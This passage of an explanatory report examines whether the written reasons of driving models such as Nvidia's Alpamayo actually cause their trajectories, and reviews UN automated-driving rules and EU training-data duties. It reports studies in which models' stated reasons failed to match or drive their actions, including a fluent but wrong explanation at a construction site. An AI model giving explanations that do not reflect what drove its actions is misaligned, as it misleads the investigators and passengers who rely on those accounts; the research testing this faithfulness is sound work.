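| Training | Grade of sentence | Agreement | Average displacement error | Close encounters |
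|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good reasons, its explanations improved but matched its trajectories less often. Improving the explanations evidently isn't enough to make the driving match them better. The rise to 0.85 is less surprising, because the training rewarded that same measure of agreement. Nvidia ran this comparison on a version with 0.5 billion weights, far smaller than the public models.

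### Results on hard scenes

To test whether reasons improve driving, Nvidia trained three versions of the small model on the same recordings. One learned only trajectories, another also learned to name actions, and the third learned to write full reasons. Each proposed six trajectories per scene, and Nvidia measured the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's trajectory and the closest proposal.

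On a set of difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 metres with trajectories only, 0.928 with actions and 0.868 with reasons. The version with reasons had an error about 13% smaller than the trajectory-only version, compared with 5% on more ordinary scenes. Naming actions without giving reasons produced about half of the gain on difficult scenes. The measure counts only the closest of the model's six proposals, so it can understate the error of a car that must follow one without knowing which will be closest.

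In closed-loop simulation, Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a trajectory-only baseline on 75 demanding scenes of 20 seconds each.

| Measure | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, without encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

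The car probably left the road less often. Nvidia also claims a 25% reduction in close encounters, but in 75 scenes that is a difference of about one scene. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. Nvidia owns all the recordings in these comparisons.

### Testing the cyclist sentence

Suppose Alpamayo approaches the merging cyclist at 10 metres per second, writes "slow down because a cyclist is merging" and plans to slow to 5. To test whether the sentence caused the slowing, an engineer can change one thing at a time and compare the trajectories.

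| Change | If the car still slows | If the car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the cyclist and let the model write a new sentence | Another cue is enough, such as the car's own speed | The cyclist caused the slowing, either directly or through the sentence |
| Keep the images and replace the sentence with "keep speed because the lane is clear" | The images and recent motion are enough, whatever the sentence | The sentence can determine the trajectory |
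| Keep the images and delete the sentence | The car did not need the sentence | The model needs some text, though perhaps not this text |
| Erase the cyclist but keep the original sentence | The sentence is enough without the cyclist, provided that the car kept its speed when the model wrote a new one | The sentence is not enough by itself |

If the new sentence still mentions a cyclist after the engineer has erased the rider, the text does not follow the images.

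The engineer should start every run from the same random seed, or the trajectories will differ by chance. She also needs to test a paraphrase, such as "reduce speed because a cyclist is moving into the lane". If the paraphrase changes the trajectory as much as the contradiction does, the model is reacting to the wording rather than the meaning. Deleting the text may disturb a model that has never planned without text, so she should also try replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

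A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee safe driving. If the model wrongly writes that the lane is clear and plans a trajectory based on that sentence, the explanation is faithful, but the car may hit a cyclist. Most developers would rather have the car slow down anyway, though the sentence would then explain less of the car's behavior.

### What happened when researchers edited the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran most of these tests on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They borrowed the method from research on language models, in which researchers edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. The table shows how far the edits moved the trajectories of three of the models on 349 recorded driving events. For each edit to the text, they subtracted the effect of a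 paraphrase.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Replace it with filler | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Blank all the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

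The meaning of the sentence clearly affects Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory. Changing the decision stated in the sentence moved the end of the trajectory by 2.1 metres on average, but deleting the sentence changed the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did. A likely explanation is that the images usually lead to the same manoeuvre as the sentence, so the sentence makes a difference only when it conflicts with them. AutoVLA, by contrast, responds more to missing text than to most changes of meaning.

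Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect for Alpamayo-1.5 is 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is harsh, because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and everything else, and one sentence about one decision could hardly matter as much. Erasing only the object named in the sentence would be a fairer comparison.

The Alpamayo-R1 version in this study had not gone through reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 had. The researchers say the two models otherwise share a design. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to meaning, which suggests that this training strengthened the link between words and action, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

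The researchers also erased the object each model had named, in 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new text described the erased object as still present, but the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

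### Agreement without causation

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's stated direction with its trajectory, without editing anything. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) from another dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

The result for Alpamayo may be too pessimistic. The researchers judged direction by where the trajectory ended, but a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later. On a road that bends right, it would end up on the right.

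AutoVLA's 93% agreement better illustrates why a match between a model's words and actions doesn't prove that the words cause the actions. In the same dataset, negating its stated decision or inserting one from another scene moved its trajectory less than 2 centimetres more than a paraphrase did. Its words and actions probably match because both depend on the same images and route instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can judge from a model's outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they can establish only by intervening. Nvidia's agreement reward measures the behavioural kind.

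### Planning without reasons or cameras

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 paper by Song, Huai and colleagues, had already reported what they call a disconnect between reasoning and planning. They trained versions of a general vision-language model with 7 billion weights on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, giving each version different information. They tested them on up to 200 scenes of each of 14 types. The scores below are for the first three seconds.

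| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion, route and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, but no motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The researchers also replaced the decision in the full version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. It still scored 92.4 and 92.2, so the written decisions had little effect on these models' plans. But a planner without cameras, which can't respond to a merging cyclist, also scored high, so the test scenes rarely required a response to what was on the road. As in nuScenes, continuing the recorded motion was usually good enough. The experiment therefore can't show how much reasoning would help in a scene where continuing is wrong.

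Song and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They mirrored the record of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned manoeuvre switched sides while the written reasoning still supported the original one. Reinforcement learning did not fix this mismatch, but their reward covered positions, speeds and the format of the answer, not agreement between text and trajectory, so Nvidia's approach might do better.

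*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Answers that the software couldn't read counted as wrong, which may partly explain the low score. A general-purpose model with the same language backbone got 70.6% right, so training for driving may have damaged this ability.

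Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to trajectory error (correlation −0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its trajectory did not change. This is compatible with the average effects in Manalu and colleagues' larger test, because a reason can affect the trajectory in some scenes and not in others.

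### What words add in a rare scene

The strongest argument for verbal explanations is that they aren't limited to a fixed set of concepts. CW-Net would need a new concept for a school bus with flashing lights, whereas a language model can already describe one. The language model may also have learned from general text that children cross in front of such a bus, even if the driving recordings contain few examples. Nvidia's list of decisions for Alpamayo includes stopping for a school bus.

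Passengers need no training to understand a sentence, and an investigator could search thousands of drives for the word "bus". *Alpamayo-R1* also suggests using the text for safety checks during the drive. If the sentence describes braking but the trajectory keeps the car at the same speed, software could raise an alarm, whichever is wrong.

The same fluency makes errors hard to notice. At a construction site, a version of Alpamayo-R1 without reinforcement learning generated the explanation that it was following a red car and not reacting to any obstacle. It had missed the barriers beside the road. A passenger who couldn't see the barriers would have found this explanation convincing. An investigator who relied on it could repair the wrong part of the system, so a logged explanation is best treated as a hypothesis to test with edited images and text.

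The evidence that reasoning improves driving in rare scenes is modest. Nvidia's 13% gain on difficult scenes comes from open-loop tests of a small model. In Seo and Joa's simulations, Alpamayo 1.5 drove somewhat worse without its written reasoning, which adds weak independent support.

Nvidia's comparisons also don't show whether the reasoning helps during training or while driving. Learning to write about cyclists may teach the network to represent them better, and this benefit could remain even if the car wrote nothing on the road. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text had a tiny effect, which fits this possibility. If the benefit does come from training, a developer could train with sentences and then leave them out on the road to save 70 milliseconds, but passengers and investigators would lose the explanation.

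A developer could separate the two effects in a rare scene by removing every school bus from the driving recordings, then training one model with written reasons and another without. Both models would then encounter stopped school buses in closed-loop simulation, and the model trained with reasons would drive each scene twice, once writing its reason and once not. If it stopped more reliably than the other model in both runs, the improvement would come from the training. If it did so only when it wrote its reason, the improvement would come from writing the reason during the drive.

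## The United Nations rules on automated driving of June 2026

Officials who decide whether a driverless car may go on sale need rules about what to examine. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts with much the same technical content, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues WP.29's documents, lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Neither covers driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so Tesla's supervised system falls outside both.

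### Two treaties

WP.29 needed two texts because its members belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan. In most member countries an authority examines each type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, a procedure called type approval. Members that apply a UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals under it.

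The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 Agreement, which covers the Global Technical Regulation. The regulation places light duties on governments and none directly on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start the process of putting some or all of the text into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation.

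American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal official approves the vehicles first. NHTSA can later test them, investigate defects and order a recall. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies, stresses that self-certification needs objective, measurable standards, because manufacturers must be able to tell for themselves whether they comply.

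The Global Technical Regulation has existed since the vote in June, but manufacturers have to follow it only where national law says so. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement that they had six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the delay as roughly one month, which doesn't fit this procedure. A country can accept the UN Regulation but postpone applying it.

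The Regulation leaves each country to decide whether to allow driverless cars on its public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. Countries that recognise a foreign approval depend on the skill of the assessor who granted it. Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competence of approval authorities applied to authorities receiving an approval, and Britain replied that it applied only to those granting one, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

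### What a manufacturer has to show

Under the draft's general standard, the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Its driving also "shall not cause collisions", and it must obey traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody has defined the human benchmark in measurable terms.

That objection is partly justified. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard. One permitted approach compares the car with a model of a human driver. For example, a model driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 50 km/h in 28 metres, so the car must avoid hitting anyone who steps out farther ahead than that. If the manufacturer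 chooses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead, the stopping distance grows to 35 metres and the standard becomes easier to meet.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which the authority audits. This is the set of procedures the company uses to look for hazards, assign responsibility, control changes and respond to incidents throughout the product's life. An auditor can check these procedures without understanding the network's weights. For example, an auditor looking into Waymo's software release of August 2025 might ask which procedure required engineers to retest the older yielding feature after the predictions it relied on had changed, and then ask for the test records.

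A safety case then sets out the claims about the car, the arguments for them and the evidence. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, track tests and drives on public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, for example by comparing simulated braking with braking on a track. The Alliance complains that these provisions are too detailed and even cover the qualifications of individual staff.

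The assessor can also run tests to check the manufacturer's results. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors base these tests on claims in the safety case and choose scenes inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars on the road and report certain events, and each car must store safety-relevant data.

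### Why there are few fixed tests

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. The session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, gives no reasons, but two are easy to infer. The rules have to cover everything from motorway driving to city taxis, and a fixed test checks only one scene, which every developer knows in advance. If the test is a dummy stepping out 30 metres ahead on a dry track, a developer can train the planner on that scene, and the authority would learn very little from a pass about how the system responds to a pedestrian behind a sheet of cardboard.

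Fixed tests have advantages that a safety case lacks. Two laboratories should get the same result, and a bad car fails however well its manufacturer argues. The Alliance also complains that the draft sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers can't tell when they have tested enough. A Commission proposal supports this complaint. In the guidance on testing how a system falls back to a safer state, it encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenes they chose and removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting sample sizes.

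A fixed list of hazards would also be hard to complete. An annex to the draft lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of road users, and some experts questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the matter.

### A fragment of a safety case

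Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a taxi with cameras and lidar. Its safety case might contain the following fragment about objects that have fallen onto the road. The details are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets at up to 50 km/h, the car avoids any object more than 30 centimetres high in its lane, even if its training data contained nothing similar. |
| Argument | The lidar registers anything that rises above the road, so perception does not have to recognise the object. The planner avoids everything the lidar registers. The car can stop within the lidar's range. |
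| Evidence | On a track, the car met 10 types of object that were not in its training data, such as a wardrobe and a wheelbarrow, 20 times each. It avoided them in all 200 runs and in 100,000 simulated runs. |
| Gap | Ten types are too few, the manufacturer chose them, and all of them reflect the laser well. |

The claim is about types of object, and the 200 runs without a failure cover only ten. Twenty runs with the same wardrobe are close to one test repeated, so the runs don't justify the failure rate below 1.5% that the 3/n bound would give for 200 independent tests. If the car mishandles a share p of all unfamiliar types, the chance that ten types picked at random reveal no failure is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches 26%. A car that fails on a quarter of unfamiliar types could therefore still produce this record.

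Even that figure assumes that the objects were chosen at random, but the manufacturer picked ones it had thought of. An assessor should ask what they have in common. All ten are solid and return a clear laser echo. A roll of wire fencing lets most of the beam through, and a wet black plastic sheet may return very little of it. The first step of the argument fails for such objects. If the simulator gives every surface a clear echo, the 100,000 simulated runs don't help, because they all rely on the same assumption.

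The assessor could bring her own objects to the track, or the manufacturer could narrow the claim to solid objects and say what protects passengers from the others. She should also check whether the car brakes too readily, because a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag might satisfy this claim but breach another provision, which forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic.

### Heat maps, concepts and features as evidence

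With an end-to-end model, the manufacturer might have no list of registered objects to rely on. It would have to argue that the car brakes because of the object itself and not another cue, such as a driver ahead swerving around it. The most direct evidence would be a second run with the swerving driver but without the object. Interpretability tools could add limited evidence.

A heat map is most useful here when it contradicts the argument. If the map is dark over the wardrobe and bright over the swerving car, the assessor has good reason to withhold approval until the manufacturer runs the second test. A map that is bright over the wardrobe supports the argument only weakly, because it doesn't show whether the wardrobe caused the braking or how the network will respond to a roll of fencing.

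After approval, the manufacturer could use a concept display like CW-Net's to log every hard stop during which all the concept values stayed low, and have engineers examine those stops. The low value for the cyclist on CW-Net's screen was a clue of this kind. The display would be poor evidence for the claim itself, because an unfamiliar object may match no concept on the list and CW-Net often reported concepts that did not match the labels.

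Sparse features could help a manufacturer find hazards it hadn't thought of. For example, the link between "car ahead" and the traffic-light score in GTRS belongs in a list of hazards, together with a test at a red light with no car in front. Altering the feature also gives direct evidence of how much the score depends on it in that scene. But if engineers search the features and find no shortcut, the assessor shouldn't accept this as evidence that no shortcut exists, because the dictionary may have no feature for it.

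All three kinds of evidence apply only to the weights that the manufacturer examined. After retraining, it would have to produce them again.

### Who checks the argument

The manufacturer writes the safety case, selects most of the evidence and has a great deal of money at stake in the result. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), whose members run vehicle registration and driver licensing, supports safety cases but wants independent reviewers, published summaries and regular updates.

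The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is more sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that rules about a company's processes set no minimum level of safety, and that outside review doesn't make the judgement less subjective. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the first point is sound, because an audit can confirm that engineers followed every procedure without revealing that the car drives past stopped school buses.

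Besides the audit, the authority reviews the safety case, runs its own tests, and later sees how the cars perform in traffic. Its tests are valuable because the manufacturer can't choose the scenes, although the Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity for complex ones. Data from the road matter most for edge cases, since a large fleet will encounter scenes that nobody put in the safety case.

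But the manufacturer also collects those data, and they may have gaps, as Tesla's records of FSD crashes do. In Austin, the school district's cameras recorded the violations. The reporting thresholds that the Alliance criticises as too broad include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. An illegal pass that hurts nobody would meet neither threshold, so it would have to fall under another category to reach the authority.

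The European Commission proposed in October 2026 to add leading indicators, which are measurements that reveal risky driving before a crash. It tested them on recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures are useful for ordinary crashes, but a taxi that passes a stopped bus in an empty lane would look normal on both.

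The drafters are still working on these checks. A British paper from the same month lists requirements in the Regulation that have no matching instructions for the assessor. The Commission also proposes explicit links from problems found on the road to corrective action and a review of the approval, which suggests that those links are not yet clear.

### The United States, China and Britain

American delegates supported the Global Technical Regulation, and the Alliance wanted the United States to vote for it. But the Alliance opposes any domestic version that conflicts with self-certification. It points out, for example, that a federal standard can't simply require cars to obey traffic rules, because states and cities write those rules and they often call for judgement. The laws on passing a school bus differ between states.

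NHTSA has so far relied on research, voluntary guidance and action after cars are on the road. For example, Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers when NHTSA began investigating their school bus violations. The agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a project on how 81 existing safety standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones. In July 2026 the agency began to revise its guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and it will take comments until July 2027. Manufacturers can ignore the guidance but must report certain crashes, although NHTSA has streamlined the reporting requirements to reduce the burden.

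In January 2026, a Chinese delegate told the drafters that China's regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese authorities approve vehicle models before sale, so they can apply requirements that depend on an assessor's judgement more easily than NHTSA can.

Britain belongs to the 1958 Agreement and has its own Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024. Under the Act, the government authorises self-driving vehicles and holds a named company responsible for how each one drives. The Act's safety standard is that of careful and competent human drivers, which is almost the same as the standard in the UN texts. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. They could give the authorities information that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's own reports.

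### What the texts contain on machine learning

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the two texts list no separate duties on machine learning, explainability or training data. The general duties apply to a learned planner as they do to any other software, so an auditor can ask how a company manages its training data. However, the summaries mention no minimum content for that data and no required method of explaining a network's behaviour.

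| Subject | Binding duties | Draft guidance | Open proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | General safety duties only | No separate topic listed | Possible requirements for end-to-end models (Japan) |
| Explaining behaviour | Storage of safety-relevant data | Proposed wording on the causes of test collisions | Part of Japan's proposal |
| Data management | Audited safety management, without listed duties on AI data | Credibility of simulation | An audited system for managing AI (Netherlands) |
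| Training data | None listed | None listed | Guidance on assessing datasets (WMG) |

SAE, the body that defines the automation levels, proposed the guidance that comes closest to a duty to explain. Under it, a manufacturer whose car collides during testing must analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the causes before the system can be approved. Doing this for an end-to-end model would require experiments, and the proposal doesn't specify which ones would be good enough.

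An earlier draft did mention artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 industry paper proposing to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence", but the paper's title doesn't indicate whether the statement imposed any duty. The same list includes a September 2025 proposal from WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, for guidance on assessing AI datasets. The May 2026 draft of the guidance covers operational design domains, safety cases, simulators and reporting, but its summary doesn't mention datasets. The guidance creates no new obligations. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

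Two governments have since asked for further work on the rules. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how an end-to-end model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. In October 2026 it proposed to identify the problems, discuss possible requirements for these models and then consider amendments. This strongly suggests that the texts adopted in June contain few or no such requirements.

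The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, which would cover a manufacturer's data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Manufacturers would not need special tests for each AI product or a new approval for each model update, which developers who retrain often would welcome. But an audit of the company's procedures would not show whether retraining had changed the car's behaviour in scenes the update was not meant to affect.

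## What regulators could ask about training data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties on training data, but those duties don't apply directly to cars. They will apply to other products that can endanger people, such as medical devices, from August 2028. A regulator examining a driving network's training data could borrow many questions from the Act.

### What the AI Act requires

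The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires developers to manage these data in ways that suit the system's purpose, and lists the subjects they must address. The table applies the main ones to stopped school buses.

| Subject in Article 10 | A question about stopped school buses |
|---|---|
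| Origin and collection | Do the scenes come from the company's own cars, a supplier or a simulator? |
| Labelling and cleaning | Does a scene count if the red lights flash but the stop arm is hidden? |
| Assumptions | Does the developer assume that the recorded drivers obeyed the law? |
| Quantity and suitability | How many scenes show a stopped bus at night? |
| Gaps | Which states and types of bus are missing, and what will the developer do about it? |

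The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must reflect the place and setting where the system will operate. If the Act covered a taxi service in Texas and Georgia, the data would have to reflect the buses and traffic laws of both states.

Representative data can still contain very few examples of a rare scene. If 1 in 20,000 scenes on the road includes a school bus with its stop arm out, a dataset of 10 million scenes with the same proportion has only 500 of them. Article 10 sets no minimum number, but it ties its standard for data to the system's intended purpose, so an assessor could argue that a taxi meant for school hours needs more of these scenes.

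Developers must also write technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including "datasheets" on where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. The developer must also describe any pretrained systems from other companies, the test data, and changes to the system over its lifetime, and supply signed and dated test reports. However, the annex requires only a general description of the datasets, so a developer could probably comply without counting how many examples they contain of rare situations, such as school buses at night.

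The datasheet format comes from "Datasheets for Datasets", a paper that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet giving its operating conditions and test results. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, suitable uses and maintenance. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, used the paper as one basis for its proposal on documenting training data.

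### Why these duties don't reach cars directly

A learned planner fits the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component, because its failure endangers people. But Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain other EU laws from most of the Act. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* shows, only the classification rule, an article on road testing and some final provisions apply to these products in full. The data duties in Article 10 and the duty to write technical documentation are not among them.

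Two of the exempting laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I cover vehicles. Regulation 2018/858 sets out how authorities approve vehicles before sale (Squire Patton Boggs, *AI Act and the auto sector*), and Regulation 2019/2144 supplements it with safety requirements. The Act amends both so that its requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes detailed rules under them for AI safety components (European Commission, *Article 109*, and the parallel amendment on ai-act-law.eu).

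This obligation falls on the Commission, and carmakers have no new duty until the Commission writes one. According to the Act's recital 49, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawmakers chose this approach because they didn't want to interfere with the existing authorities and procedures in each sector. That is sensible, since a manufacturer would otherwise need two assessments of the same car. But "taken into account" leaves the Commission free to turn Article 10 into anything from a detailed list of requirements for driving data to a single sentence.

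The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, does not make Article 10 binding on carmakers. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments leave the quality criteria in Article 10 unchanged but move a rule on sensitive personal data to a new Article 4a. They postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also add Article 60a, which lets EU countries allow road tests of AI in vehicles if the developer and the authority agree on a test plan.

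The amendments also move the machinery law into Section B, but under them the Commission must write matching requirements for machines, to apply by 2 August 2028. For vehicles, the recitals say only that such requirements will follow "in due course". *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, also lists August 2028 for vehicle safety components, but this doesn't fit Article 2(2).

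The EU's technical rules for driverless cars, Regulation 2022/1426, are older than the AI Act. As adopted in 2022, they cover fully automated vehicles built in small series, a limit described in a related act on EUR-Lex as allowing a "progressive but quick introduction of the technology". Manufacturers must pass an audit of their safety management, scenario tests and an assessment of their simulators. The provisions on data mostly concern the data that cars must record and the data that manufacturers use to validate the simulators. The Commission adopted the regulation under the vehicle law that Article 109 of the AI Act amends, so it would have to take Article 10 of that Act into account if it revised the rules for AI components.

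ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary standard published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset as something that engineers specify, build, check and maintain. Engineers work out which data they need from the hazards they have identified. If the list of hazards includes passing a stopped school bus, they have a reason to specify scenes with buses at night, however rare these are in traffic. For edge cases, this is a better starting point than asking whether the data are representative, although it still depends on somebody listing the hazard.

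### A specimen record

A useful record would divide the data into slices, which are subsets that share stated conditions, such as school buses at night. The record below is for a fictional robotaxi company that wants to operate in Texas, Arizona, California and Georgia. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Size | 10,000,000 recorded scenes, of which 500 show a deployed stop arm: 480 by day and 20 at night |
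| Sources | 430 of the 500 from the company's cars with human drivers, 70 from a dashcam supplier |
| States | Texas 310, Arizona 120, California 70, Georgia 0 |
| Bus types | 460 full-size buses with a bonnet, 40 with a flat front, no short buses |
| Labelling rule | The stop arm is visible and fully extended in at least one image |
| Label errors | Second annotators rejected 6 of 200 labels they checked (3%). They found no missed stop arm in 10,000 scenes drawn at random from the rest. |
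| Recorded drivers, day | 410 waited, 45 passed illegally, 25 had no duty to stop |
| Recorded drivers, night | 12 waited, 8 passed illegally |
| Simulated scenes | 5,000 in addition, all in daylight |
| Separate test | 150 recorded scenes, 20 of them at night, with no failure at night |
| Changes since the last release | Added the supplier's 70 scenes to the training data. Eight of the night test scenes come from the same supplier. |

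An assessor would quickly find that the training data has no scenes from Georgia and no short buses. None of the 5,000 simulated scenes added to it shows a bus at night.

The labelling rule also leaves out buses whose lights are flashing while the stop arm is out of view, even though drivers may still have to stop. The Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a bus from the side opposite the stop arm, so this slice might not include a similar recording.

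The record also contains bad examples. About 10% of the drivers who had to stop passed illegally by day, compared with 40% at night. A planner that imitates the night recordings would learn from 12 drivers who waited and 8 who didn't. The company would have to find those 8 scenes before it could delete them or relabel them as examples of what to avoid.

The figure of 500 labelled scenes is itself uncertain. The second annotators found no missed stop arm in 10,000 other scenes, but by the 3/n bound, up to 3 in 10,000 such scenes could still contain one. Across the whole dataset, that would be up to about 3,000 scenes, six times the number labelled, and nobody has checked what the drivers did in them.

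### Twenty clean scenes

The company's car handled all 20 night scenes in the separate test correctly. With so few scenes, the exact form of the bound is slightly better than 3/n:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A planner that fails in about 14% of such scenes would still have a 5% chance of passing this 20-scene test without a mistake. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 scenes without a mistake. If the 20 scenes show only four different buses, the evidence is even weaker.

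The last entry in the record raises the possibility of leakage, where information from the test gets into the training data. The supplier may have cut one long recording into pieces and sold some for training and others for testing. The network could then do well on the test because its training data included the same bus on the same street, recorded a few seconds earlier. If the assessor excludes the supplier's eight scenes, 12 remain, and the bound rises from 14% to 22%.

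Checking for leakage is fairly easy if the company keeps the time and place of every recording. The company can then assign whole drives, or whole streets, to either training or testing. Searching for near-identical images helps with data from suppliers, who may have removed the times and places.

### Why the record can't predict what the car will do

Suppose two companies train networks on these same scenes. One network learns to wait when it detects flashing red lights, and the other learns to wait when the cars around it have stopped, which works in most of the recordings because other traffic usually stops for the bus. Both companies would submit the same record, but on a street with no other cars, the first company's taxi would wait for a stopped bus and the second's would drive past it.

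Regulators also can't tell from the number of examples alone whether a network will recognise a bus. A network may apply what it learned from 480 daytime buses to buses at night, and then 20 night scenes are plenty. It may also learn a detail found only in the 5,000 simulated scenes and fail to recognise real buses.

Some faults have little to do with the school bus scenes in the training data. If Waymo's account of its recall is right, a million well-labelled buses might not have prevented the fault behind it. A training record also wouldn't include the remote worker's wrong answer on East Oltorf Street.

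*TechOps* (2025), a paper with documentation templates for the AI Act, presents such records as a way to assess a system's behaviour, limitations and risks. They are much more useful for assessing limitations than for the other two. The missing Georgia scenes are a good reason to test the taxi with Atlanta's buses, at night, on an empty street, before it carries passengers there, though they don't show that it will fail. If it does fail, developers can also use the record to help decide what data to collect next.

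### Tracing an output back to its examples

Data attribution tries to connect the record to a particular decision. It estimates how much each training example contributed to an output, such as the score for waiting behind a bus. The simplest definition imagines removing one example and training again:

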